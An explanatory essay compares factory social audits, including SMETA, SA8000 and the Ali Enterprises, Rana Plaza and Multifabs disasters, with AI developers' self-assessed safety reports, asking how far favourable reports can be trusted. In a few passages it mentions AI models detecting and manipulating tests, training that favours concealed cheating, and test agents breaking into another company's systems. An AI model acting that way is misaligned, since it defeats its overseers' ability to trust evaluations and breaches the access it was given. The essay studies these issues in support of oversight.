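# How far AI developers' reports on their own safety can be trusted: the evidence from factory audits

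## How factories and AI developers report on safety, and who checks the reports

A social audit is a private inspection of working conditions at a supplier, usually a factory, against a code set by a buyer or certification scheme. Brands and retailers have relied on these audits since the 1990s to learn whether the people who make their goods earn legal wages and can escape a fire. But developers of advanced AI systems do most of their safety checking themselves. They write their own safety rules, test their own models and publish the results, and outsiders can verify little of what they publish.

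Researchers have used about thirty years of factory audits to measure how often problems were missed or hidden. AI safety reports are only a few years old. The evidence from factories can help readers judge how far to trust them, but only where the two systems work alike, so readers need to know who does what in each.

### Why brands began to inspect their suppliers

Brands took up social audits under public pressure. They had moved production to countries where labour law was weak or inspectors were few, and journalists and campaigners investigated the conditions there. Levi Strauss adopted a code of conduct for its foreign suppliers in 1992, the first company to do so according to The Broker's *The regulation gap*. Nike and Reebok soon followed. Wal-Mart adopted a code for its contractors after the NBC programme Dateline filmed children working for its garment suppliers in Bangladesh. Toys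 "R" Us pledged not to use child labour after a boycott of Chinese-made toys, one of several such cases in The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001).

A code changes little until somebody visits the factory to see whether managers follow it. Gap hired an independent agency to monitor a contractor in 1995, and Workforce reported that by some accounts no apparel maker had done this before. Dozens of multinationals set up monitoring programmes in the years after. Esbenshade (2018) notes that such monitoring is also called private regulation. Companies were hiring inspectors to do work that governments did badly or not at all. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites the industry association's own estimate that the auditing industry has more than US$300 million a year in revenue.

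The founders of the social audit borrowed the idea from financial auditing but left out much of the regulation. As Type Investigations points out, a social audit is voluntary, and for-profit inspection firms compete for the contracts.

### A standard audit, step by step

The most widely used version is SMETA, the Sedex Members' Ethical Trade Audit. In 2004, a group of retailers founded Sedex, a data platform that suppliers and buyers join. SMETA auditors check a site against local law and the Ethical Trading Initiative's Base Code, which is based on the conventions of the International Labour Organisation. Other schemes differ mainly in their checklists.

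Under Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026), an audit company must first provide a quote that states its fees, the number of auditor-days, who will receive the report, and the scope, meaning what the auditor has to examine and therefore what the result can cover. A "two-pillar" audit covers labour standards, health and safety, and a basic look at environmental management. A "four-pillar" audit adds business ethics and a fuller environmental check for only half a day more on site, and Sedex warns auditors that the document review for these extra modules will probably amount to an "assisted self-assessment". A factory cannot exclude a production line from the scope, but a workers' dormitory outside the perimeter is included only if the client asks. The audit typically doesn't cover the buyer's own conduct, such as paying prices too low to cover legal wages.

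A SMETA visit follows fixed stages, which Sedex (2024) describes in its manual for suppliers. The auditor holds an opening meeting with senior managers and any union or worker representatives, tours the site, interviews managers and workers, reviews records, and holds a closing meeting. The auditor chooses the route of the tour, and production must be running. At least 60% of the peak workforce must be employed at the time, so that a factory cannot schedule its audit for the quiet season. Under SA8000, a rival scheme, the auditor typically tours the factory in the morning, reviews the books after lunch, and then interviews workers.

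Auditors rely heavily on worker interviews, because wage slips and time sheets come from management. Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 5 Checklists* (2025) has the auditor, not the factory, select the workers. The auditor interviews them in private, some alone and some in groups, and may not pass on anything that would identify the speaker. These rules do not prevent coaching, which means telling workers or managers in advance what to say to an auditor. If an auditor notices an attempt to deceive or obstruct them, Sedex treats the attempt as a "critical" breach in its own right.

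At the closing meeting, the auditor goes through the problems, managers may produce further evidence, and both sides sign a corrective action plan with deadlines. Sedex, not the auditor, sets the severity of each type of breach in advance, and hides it from the auditor until after the visit so that managers have one less thing to try to bargain over. The audit company uploads the full report within 15 days. If the factory does not then release it to its customers, Sedex does so automatically.

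A clean report is one that finds no serious problem, whether or not one exists. If the auditor does find a problem, the audit company follows up, generally within six months, by reviewing photographs and documents remotely or by visiting again. Corrections to wages or hours always require a visit. The factory must book the follow-up with the same audit company, so the follow-up tests whether the factory has fixed the reported problems but gives no evidence on whether the first auditor missed others. Testing the auditor requires a backcheck, a second, independent measurement of something the auditor has already reported.

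All of this happens quickly. The table below gives Sedex's minimum sizes for a two-pillar audit, except for the last row, which is a recommendation for very large sites.

| Workers at the site | Auditor-days | Workers interviewed | Hours of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–100 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 101–500 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| 501–1,000 | 3 | 42 | 8.5 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 4 | 52 | 12.5 |
| 15,001–20,000 | 8 | 135 | 26 |

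In a factory of 500 people, the auditor interviews about one worker in twenty, six of them alone and another twenty in four groups of five, in sessions that average 36 minutes. In a factory of 20,000, the share falls below 1%. Audits are also cheap. A 2021 academic study of a supplier to 70 brands, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they cost between US$645 and US$3,700. By comparison, an auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of one Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Buyers rarely commission such investigations unless a scandal has reached the front page or the United States is threatening an import ban.

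### Notice, payment and readers

Sites get one of three levels of notice before an audit. In an announced audit the site knows the date, in a semi-announced audit it knows only a window of dates, and in an unannounced audit it knows neither. For semi-announced audits, Sedex requires a window of at least three weeks and lets the site block up to one day a week, or four days a month.

How much warning a factory should get before an audit is still disputed. In early 2025 Sedex proposed abolishing announced audits to make its data more accurate. Many buyers and auditors supported the change. Suppliers opposed it, some because their personnel staff and records were at another location, and some because they wrongly thought every audit would become unannounced. Among participants in the consultation webinars, 46% expected the promised benefits and 47% did not. Sedex's *Updates to SMETA guidance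 following external consultation* (2025) describes a compromise in which audits are semi-announced by default. Announced audits are still allowed, but anyone who books one must log a reason, which Sedex will neither approve nor refuse. Suppliers are also Sedex members, and in this case the companies being inspected helped decide how much warning they would get.

A buyer, a supplier, the factory or any other party with a legitimate interest may order and pay for a SMETA audit. In the 2021 study of the supplier to 70 brands, the brand made the factory pay the auditors in nearly half the cases. Many factories in India also hire a consultant, who prepares them for the inspection and puts them in touch with an audit firm.

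The audit report goes to the customers linked to the site on the Sedex platform, but not to the public. Type Investigations found that workers have no right to learn what the auditors discovered about their own workplace.

A certificate is a stronger claim than an audit report. A SMETA report lists findings, which Sedex regards as current for 24 months. SMETA has no pass mark, and Sedex forbids audit companies to issue certificates for it. In a certification scheme, an accredited firm declares that the site meets a standard, typically after giving it time to correct what the first audit found. The certificate is valid for between six months and three years, depending on the scheme, and the certifier can withdraw it. SA8000, which the New York organisation Social Accountability International (SAI) created in 1997, has a three-year cycle of repeat visits that uses all three kinds of notice.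 SAI's *Unannounced SA8000 Audits* explains that short notice is meant to stop a site "from altering normal activities and practices". A certificate is convenient for a buyer in a hurry because it reduces a long list of findings to a single result, but outsiders generally cannot see those findings.

### What AI developers publish

An AI developer's safety reporting starts from its safety framework, the published rules for which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. OpenAI and Google have frameworks of their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, names four capabilities that call for stronger protection:

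- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential;
- standing in for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons of this sort;
- working with enough access and autonomy, for example inside an AI company, that a model could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences;
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of top research teams.

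For each capability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what the whole industry should do. It does not commit itself to the industry list, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. The framework is voluntary, although California and other jurisdictions now have laws that relate to such documents.

A model card or system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Such cards are long, and this one runs to more than 200 pages according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary by a regular reader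 of them. The commentary describes their usual contents as the model's safety, alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its makers intend) and welfare.

A risk report covers more than one model release. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk from what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and gives its reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. Its second report, covering February to July 2026, ran to 186 pages. Two of the four ratings went up, but neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers.

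Most of the judgments in these documents are self-assessments, in which the developer decides whether its own model or conduct meets its own framework. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) marked the goal as achieved because staff had finished the report and sent it to the company's leadership. Outside readers cannot verify that the report exists or judge its quality.

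Some documents also go through an external reviewer, a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety claims, regardless of who pays for the work.

### From an internal test to a published sentence

Take one claim from the August 2026 risk report, that the risk from AI automating research and development is "low".

It depends first on a definition of the danger, which Anthropic alone wrote. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means double the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in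 all. Progress at double that rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. The threshold in principle also covers research on energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

Anthropic also chooses the tests on its own. It writes in its framework that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a reasonable admission in a fast-moving field, but it means the company chooses the tests when it already has a model to release. By August, its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure improvement. The rating stayed at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", according to the cybersecurity summary.

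The threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so Anthropic alone again decides what counts as meeting it. To judge the second condition, the company must estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the difference from actual progress. Outsiders have little of the internal evidence they would need to redo the estimate. A SMETA auditor has far less discretion than Anthropic, because someone else has set the severity of a locked fire exit before the auditor arrives.

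Anthropic then drafts the report, reviews it internally and removes passages it considers too sensitive to publish. An external reviewer can have some influence at this stage. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the previous risk report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material its staff had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in ways METR had anticipated in its review. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy.

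The developer granted METR unusually good access. Anthropic selects its reviewers, but according to its log of policy changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within the company's governance, has had the power to approve the selection and to request a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers across the industry who share confidential information do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. A reader who has only the public documents usually cannot tell whether a developer softened a bad finding or left it out.

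A developer can edit its report after publication. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected the model's name on several figures and the setting at which the model had done best on one test, and listed the changes at the front. Correcting errors openly speaks well of a publisher, but it depends on the publisher finding the error or accepting that there is one.

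Even a developer's safety framework can change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led this year's rewrite conceded that readers had easily taken earlier versions as a promise to pause development unilaterally if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### The roles side by side

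| Role | Factory social audit | AI developer's safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected party | The factory | The developer and its models |
| Author of the standard | A buyer, an industry body or a certification scheme | Usually the developer |
| Payer | The buyer, the supplier or the factory | The developer for its own tests; the terms of outside reviews are rarely public |
| Inspector | A private audit firm | The developer's staff, sometimes with an external reviewer |
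| Witnesses | Workers and managers | The model under test and the developer's staff |
| Reader of the report | The factory's customers, but not the public | Anyone, with redactions; insiders and some reviewers see more |
| Penalty for a bad result | Lost orders or a lost certificate | Measures in the framework, which the developer applies to itself; legal penalties in some places |

AI developers' safety reports are more accessible than factory audits. Anyone can download a system card and dispute its claims, but a garment worker cannot read the audit of her own factory.

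Unlike a coached worker, who knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, an AI model may have no such knowledge or motive. But it may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. Anthropic declines in its framework to guarantee future safety, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

How much a good report is worth also depends on who writes the rules. A factory must follow rules that someone else wrote, and its managers cannot redefine the legal working week when orders pile up. An AI developer usually writes its own rules and can change them between reports. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

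The other difference is what a reader can do about a bad report. A brand that dislikes what it finds can demand repairs and eventually stop ordering. Brands often neglect to use this power. One auditor told Human Rights Watch about meeting a brand's representative a year after an audit and realising that nobody at the brand had read the report. Still, the threat gives a factory a strong reason to fix its faults, or to hide them. Few readers of a system card have comparable power. A large corporate customer could cancel a contract over a weak safety case, but a researcher or an ordinary user who finds the same weakness can do little except publicise it. Brundage and colleagues observe that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the consequences of AI companies' decisions but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

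## Theory: why a favourable report can be wrong

A reader who cannot visit the factory or test the AI model has to decide how much to trust a favourable report. Researchers give three main explanations of how such a report can mislead. The auditor may depend on the company it inspects, the company may hide its faults, or the company may follow every rule and still cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Simple arithmetic shows how much these possibilities should worry a reader.

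### What a clean report is worth

In an invented example, 30 of 100 companies have a serious safety gap. The auditor never reports a gap that doesn't exist, so the 70 sound companies all get clean reports. The detection rate is the share of real gaps that the auditor finds and reports. At a detection rate of 80%, the auditor reports 24 of the 30 gaps. The other 6 companies also get clean reports, so 6 of the 76 clean reports (8%) are wrong. At a rate of 20%, the auditor reports only 6 gaps, so 24 of the 94 clean reports (26%) are wrong.

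Before any check, a given company had a 30% chance of having a gap. A clean report from the better check lowers that to 8%, but one from the worse check, which could be worded identically, lowers it only to 26%, so the reader learns almost nothing from it.

If p is the share of companies with a gap and d is the detection rate, the share of clean reports that are wrong is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The table applies this formula to other invented cases.

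| Companies with a gap | Wrong clean reports if the auditor reports 80% of gaps | 50% of gaps | 20% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 30 of 100 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| 60 of 100 | 23% | 43% | 55% |

In *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*, Kraft, Valdés and Zheng describe a buyer who starts with a belief about how responsible a supplier is. An audit report is an imperfect signal of that responsibility because it gives only a snapshot. It is hard to know how much weight to give such a signal, because auditors and AI developers seldom publish their detection rate, the share of existing problems they find. Usually they don't know it, since measuring it requires a second check of the same sites or models.

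A second clean report helps only if the second auditor can catch what the first one missed. If two independent checks each find 20% of gaps, 89 companies in the example would have a clean record, and about 19 of those records (22%) would be wrong. If the same coached answers fool both auditors, the share of wrong records stays at 26%.

### When the inspected party chooses the auditor

Suppose a factory can choose its audit firm. One firm reports locked fire exits and forged time sheets, and the factory loses an order, so the next year it hires a different firm. This can lower standards even if nobody takes a bribe or lies, because strict firms lose clients to lenient ones and inspectors learn which findings cause trouble. An auditor in this position might find 24 of the 30 gaps in the example and report only 6.

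This account assumes that the inspected party can switch auditors, that auditors rarely face consequences for missing a fault, and that readers can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. If they could, a clean report from a strict auditor would be worth more, and well-run factories would pay extra for it.

Financial auditors have faced the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and warn that the bias may be unconscious. They suggest that insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay the auditors instead, but found little evidence on how well such arrangements work. A field trial in Gujarat, India, is one of the few direct tests.

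Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to AI in *Outsider Oversight*, after surveying audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They found clear precedents for auditors being compromised because the audited company had selected, paid or employed them. They also pointed out that a company that controls publication can distort an honest audit afterwards, and gave the example of an audit that consultants carried out for HireVue, a maker of hiring software.

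### When hiding a fault costs less than fixing it

The detection rate can also fall because the company hides problems from the auditor. In *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, Plambeck and Taylor model a supplier that can spend money on making its factory safer or on stopping an auditor from noticing that it is unsafe. The buyer decides how thoroughly to audit and drops a supplier that fails.

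Let r be the chance that the factory is safe, h the chance that hiding works, and a the chance that an audit exposes an unsafe factory when the supplier hides nothing. The supplier fails the audit with probability a × (1 − r) × (1 − h). It can reduce this probability by raising either r or h, but raising one makes raising the other less useful. The audit therefore gives a supplier that hides problems well little reason to make its factory safe.

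Now suppose the buyer audits harder, so that a rises from 50% to 60%, and the supplier responds by raising h from 60% to 72%. An unsafe factory's chance of failing the audit falls from 20% (0.5 × 0.4) to about 17% (0.6 × 0.28). The buyer has paid for a stricter audit that catches fewer unsafe factories, and the supplier has less reason to make its factory safe.

Plambeck and Taylor call the circumstances in which this happens the "backfiring condition". It depends on how quickly hiding becomes more expensive. If each further bit of hiding costs much more than the last, the supplier will soon do better to invest in care. Formally, if h is the probability that hiding succeeds, the condition holds when the marginal cost of hiding, divided by the rate at which that marginal cost rises, exceeds 1 − h. If the cost of hiding is proportional to the square of h, this means that hiding works more than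 half the time. More generally, the condition holds whenever the supplier is likely to hide successfully.

Harsher penalties can backfire too. If the buyer publicises bad audit reports, failing an audit does the supplier more harm, which gives it a stronger reason to hide problems. Even penalties for deceiving the auditor can make the factory less safe. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the buyer starts cancelling contracts when it detects hiding. The success rate of hiding falls from 93% to 71%, but the chance that the factory is safe also falls slightly, from 10% to 9.5%, because a supplier that may lose the contract anyway has less to gain from preventing an accident. In another example, the supplier has to compensate the buyer for any harm. The buyer then has less to lose, so it audits less, and the chance that the factory is safe falls from 36% to 28%. These numbers show what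 is possible and are not estimates for any real industry.

Under the backfiring condition, a buyer can improve safety by paying the supplier less. The supplier hides to keep the profit it makes on the contract, so a smaller profit gives it less reason to hide.

Plambeck and Taylor had only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common. In a press release carried by Newswise, Taylor gave examples: software that produces two sets of records, concealed wastewater pipes, and workers too afraid for their jobs to speak freely. He recommended making it harder to hide problems, for example by giving workers a hotline to report hazards.

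There is also good evidence that enforcement can work. In an experiment by Boudreau (2021), 29 multinational firms enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at a randomly chosen subset of 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. Compliance rose and measures of safety improved. A working committee is probably harder to fake than a time sheet, so the backfiring condition may not hold here. But only the better-managed factories improved, and workers at the poorly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs.

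### When following the rules does not bring the result

A report can mislead even if the auditor is honest and the company hides nothing. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, distinguishes two kinds of "decoupling", in which rules fail to produce their intended results. A company may adopt a policy on paper and ignore it in practice, or it may follow the policy faithfully and still not achieve its purpose because the policy was unsuited to it. An auditor who finds every breach of the rules can still miss the second kind of failure.

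Wijen expects both kinds where outsiders have trouble seeing what is going on. He gives three reasons for this trouble: outsiders can't observe how companies behave, companies in different places use many different practices, and each outcome has so many interacting causes that nobody can tell which practice produced it.

Wijen argues that the obvious remedy, writing concrete, uniform rules and enforcing them strictly, makes the second problem worse. Inspectors can easily check a flat ban on child labour, but some smallholders told researchers that enforcing it reduced family income and made their children less likely to go to school. Fairtrade required small farmers to join cooperatives, and critics found that this worsened exploitation by local cocoa bosses. Looser rules can be adapted to local conditions, but companies can more easily pretend to follow them. Wijen thinks standard-setters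 can reduce this trade-off, for example by adding local variants to a common core of rules, but cannot eliminate it. His paper illustrates the argument with examples but does not test it. He limits it to opaque fields and notes that, by contrast, strict doping tests in sport need not get in the way of fair play.

Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, looked for this pattern in data from a global clothing supplier and a global retailer of home products. Harvard Business School's summary of the study for managers, which has the same title, reports that Chinese factories with higher audit scores, or with more years as a supplier to the brand, did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social insurance, although larger and foreign-owned factories did. These are correlations from two companies' supply chains, but they count against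 treating an audit score as a measure of how workers fare. Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, reviews Kuruvilla's later book, which reached a similar result and found that in some countries more than half of audits were unreliable.

### Whether the accounts fit AI developers

AI developers choose their reviewers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that a developer typically invites outside evaluators or commissions and pays them, and controls the terms either way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

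Payment may matter less here than in factory audits, because philanthropists fund much of the outside review. But a reviewer who takes no money from developers still needs access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need may put reviewers under implicit pressure to avoid findings that would annoy a developer. There are only a few leading developers, so a reviewer who falls out with one loses access to a large part of the field.

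The small number of reviewers partly offsets this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. A factory can replace a strict audit firm without anyone noticing, but a developer that dropped a well-known reviewer would struggle to find one as respected, and outsiders would ask why. Still, as long as outside review is voluntary, the developer can release its model without it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum contract conditions under which reviewers keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on the outcome. These conditions protect what a reviewer writes but don't oblige the developer to invite the same reviewer back.

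The evasion account requires a serious penalty for failure and an easy way to avoid it. A developer whose model crosses a threshold in its safety framework may have to delay the release to add safeguards while competitors go ahead. Hiding problems from an outside reviewer also looks fairly easy. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users and rarely have more than a few weeks for an assessment. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

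None of this is evidence that any developer has hidden a result. Developers assess most of their safety claims themselves, so for those claims they have no auditor to deceive. They can choose gentler tests or set a threshold that is hard to reach, which is easier than deception and breaks no rule. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' frameworks often set very high levels for unacceptable risk, and that claims about safeguards are often vague. If critics attach heavier consequences to crossing a threshold, developers may respond with vaguer thresholds. Similarly, *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows mathematically that penalising an AI system in training for detected cheating can favour concealed cheating.

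Decoupling seems the closest fit of the three. The outcomes that matter most, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, are rare or have never happened, so nobody can compare test results with a record of harm. According to Brundage and colleagues, reviewers also use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't state what counts as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a specified version and use of a system, because a model's risks change with how people configure and use it. A developer could therefore run every test in its framework, report the results honestly, and still show little about the risk.

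Wijen's trade-off also applies. Because Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance, it can replace a test that is no longer informative, but outsiders have no fixed rule to check the company against. If a regulator imposed a uniform list of tests, outsiders could check compliance, but uninformative tests would be harder to replace.

### Reasons to expect more of AI developers

Wijen notes that low-profile companies can misbehave unseen more easily, but the leading AI developers are well known. People may not know which factory made their shirts, whereas a serious accident with a well-known AI model would immediately damage its developer's reputation. In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a supplier takes more care when it bears more of the cost of an accident. Brundage and colleagues accept that reputation, competition and the law lead most top developers to do some safety testing. But a problem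 damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it, and Brundage and colleagues also warn that bad press after an honest disclosure could encourage developers to obscure the next problem.

Legal liability similarly has both good and bad effects. A developer that could be sued over an accident has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason not to knowingly publish a false test result, which a future opponent could use as evidence in court. But its lawyers may therefore prefer statements too vague for anyone to prove false.

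Staff at AI developers are a stronger safeguard than staff in most factories. An AI researcher understands the tests and can usually find another job, while a sewing-machine operator who contradicts her manager may lose her only income. Speaking out is still risky. Raji and colleagues describe how Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and how Facebook reportedly suppressed staff warnings about bias and misinformation. Insiders eventually made both cases public, but neither company's internal checks had worked as intended.

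AI developers' records may be the best argument for trusting them more than factories, but outsiders seldom see the records that matter. Factory managers can tidy a shop floor and send underage workers home for a day, whereas a developer's computers log training runs and tests automatically, and a forger would have to make many such logs agree. Wijen noted in 2014 that electronic monitoring had made strict oversight cheaper. Digital records can still be falsified, as the factories with two sets of books show. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely if ever get access to training data or a model's internal workings, and have trouble verifying even whether a developer has changed the model during a test.

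Records are also useful only if somebody reads them in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the incident.

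## Case reports: factories that passed audits before people died

Outsiders can rarely compare an audit report with the factory it describes, because the report is usually confidential. After a fatal accident they sometimes can, because engineers examine what is left of the building, survivors describe what it was like before, and lawyers or campaigners get hold of the audits.

Three accidents in Pakistan and Bangladesh allow this comparison, although much of the evidence comes from the auditors' opponents. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) covers all three and was written for the Clean Clothes Campaign, which advocates for garment workers. *Legal interventions and transnational alliances in the Ali Enterprises case* (Saage-Maaß, 2022) is by a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which helped survivors bring several of the legal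 cases. The auditing firms reject responsibility, mainly by disputing what their clients had hired them to do and whether their reports caused any deaths.

### Ali Enterprises, Karachi, 2012

Ali Enterprises made clothes mainly for the German retailer KiK, which by its own account bought about 70% of the factory's output. Its owners hired RINA, an Italian certification firm, to certify the factory under SA8000. RINA gave the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA. According to SAI, which owns the standard, two RI&CA auditors spent ten auditor-days on site over two visits. Sedex requires eight for a factory of 20,000 people. If SAI's figure is right, the auditors were not short of time.

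RINA issued the certificate around 20 August 2012. Three weeks later, on the evening of 11 September, a fire broke out on the ground floor and killed at least 258 workers.

The auditors had judged health and safety satisfactory. They wrote that every floor had two exits, that the exits were unlocked and clear, and that workers had received fire training. Kelly and colleagues list the problems found after the fire: locked fire escapes, blocked windows, a fire alarm that did not work, piles of garments in front of the exits, and only one emergency exit on each of the first and second floors. RINA produced a certificate for an evacuation training session that SAI later acknowledged could not have taken place.

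Some of these errors are hard to explain as carelessness. The auditors described one production unit where there were three. They left out a wooden mezzanine on which many workers died, although anyone entering the block that housed it would have seen it immediately. A fire expert working for the Italian prosecutor concluded that they had never entered the block. According to Saage-Maaß, SAI's own investigation found serious shortcomings and fraudulent behaviour in the certification process.

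KiK had commissioned four audits of its own between 2007 and 2011, and the auditors raised concerns about fire safety only in the first. Anyone who read the whole file in August 2012 would have seen one early warning followed by three reassuring audits and a certificate, and could reasonably have concluded that the factory had fixed the problem.

After the fire, SAI temporarily stopped new SA8000 certificates in Pakistan and required unannounced safety visits there. It also had certifiers recheck health and safety at every SA8000 site worldwide, and later banned them from subcontracting audits in high-risk countries. In 2019 RINA could still award the certificate everywhere except Pakistan.

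A Karachi court acquitted the factory's owners in 2020 and blamed the fire on arsonists, on evidence that Saage-Maaß considers weak. Arson would not explain why the exits were locked. Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the fire and the workers' escape routes and concluded that a few minor improvements to the building could have saved hundreds of lives.

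### Rana Plaza, Dhaka, 2013

The five garment factories in Rana Plaza supplied at least 29 international brands. In June 2012 the Indian subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, on the third floor. The client was a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a European industry scheme now called amfori BSCI, and the auditors applied its 2009 code. They spent three auditor-days on site, and the audit result was valid for three years. Another inspection company, Bureau Veritas, audited New Wave, also in the building, for the Canadian retailer Loblaws.

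The building collapsed on 24 April 2013, ten months after the Phantom Apparel audit, and killed more than 1,130 people. It was not designed for heavy machinery, and the extra floors on top violated building regulations.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors had reported that the factory had its legal approvals and that "the building and machine layout is process based, good construction quality". The audit report is not public, but Kelly and colleagues quote this passage from a copy they have.

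TÜV Rheinland has said since the collapse, and repeated in its press release *Bangladesh* (2018), that "the examination of construction defects was not the subject of the audits". It argued that social auditors check labour rights and working conditions and have no expertise in structural engineering. On the complainants' side, ECCHR's *More for show than safety* concedes that the firm may have had no instructions to assess the structure, but asks why its auditors then described the construction as good.

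TÜV Rheinland's reply fairly answers the charge that its auditors should have predicted the collapse, but it doesn't explain the praise. Although the phrase looks like a passing remark, perhaps a stock one, a buyer in Europe could not have known that it was not based on an engineer's assessment. If the auditors had not examined the structure, they should have said so.

The building may also have been within the audit's scope, although the firm suggests otherwise. BSCI's code required a "safe and healthy workplace", its contract required auditors to be competent in industrial safety, and its guidelines told factories to inspect their buildings regularly. The scope was already unclear in 2005, when the Spectrum factory in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 64 workers. BSCI responded that checking a building's construction went beyond what social audits cover, but that its members had increased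 their efforts to improve the situation.

Kelly and colleagues report that children were working in the factory. The auditors also missed this, even though looking for child labour is one of the main purposes of a social audit.

According to Kelly and colleagues, BSCI promised after the collapse to strengthen its system but did not investigate the audits in the building or penalise TÜV Rheinland. Brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement under which independent engineers inspect factories and publish what they find.

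### Multifabs, Dhaka, 2017

The fashion retailer Lindex had TÜV Rheinland carry out a one-day BSCI audit of the Multifabs factory, apparently in about June 2016. By then BSCI had rewritten its code to mention the "stability and safety of the equipment and buildings". On 3 July 2017, an unsafe and uncertified boiler exploded on the factory's ground floor. The explosion blew out the walls of the room, brought down part of the building and killed 13 people.

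The auditors had given the factory a B for health and safety and a B overall, which meant it needed no follow-up visit. They called it "well maintained with safety devices" but listed nine shortcomings, including generators without permits, seven of fifteen electricians without a certificate of competence, and workers who did not understand the evacuation plan.

The Accord's findings, which anyone could read online, were very different from the audit's. Its engineers had first inspected Multifabs in April 2014 and had returned several times. About a month before TÜV Rheinland's audit, they had listed 131 hazards and confirmed repairs to 68, leaving 63. The factory still had no sprinklers or proper fire doors. BSCI required its auditors to review all available safety documents, but Kelly and colleagues found that the audit summary omitted nearly all of these hazards.

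The Accord's reports should have made the auditors more suspicious of the factory, but would not have pointed them to the boiler, because the Accord left boilers to government inspectors and its engineers had not looked at this one. TÜV Rheinland's auditors did have to consider the machinery, but they seem to have accepted a maintenance schedule as proof that it was sound. According to press reports, at least one worker raised concerns about the boiler shortly before it exploded, but nobody took them seriously. After the explosion, the Accord began a pilot programme of boiler inspections.

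### Scope, detection and follow-up

The three accidents had different causes, and the audits failed for different reasons. An audit can fail to prevent an accident because the danger is outside its scope, because the auditor misses the danger or leaves it out of the report, or because nobody acts on what the auditor reports.

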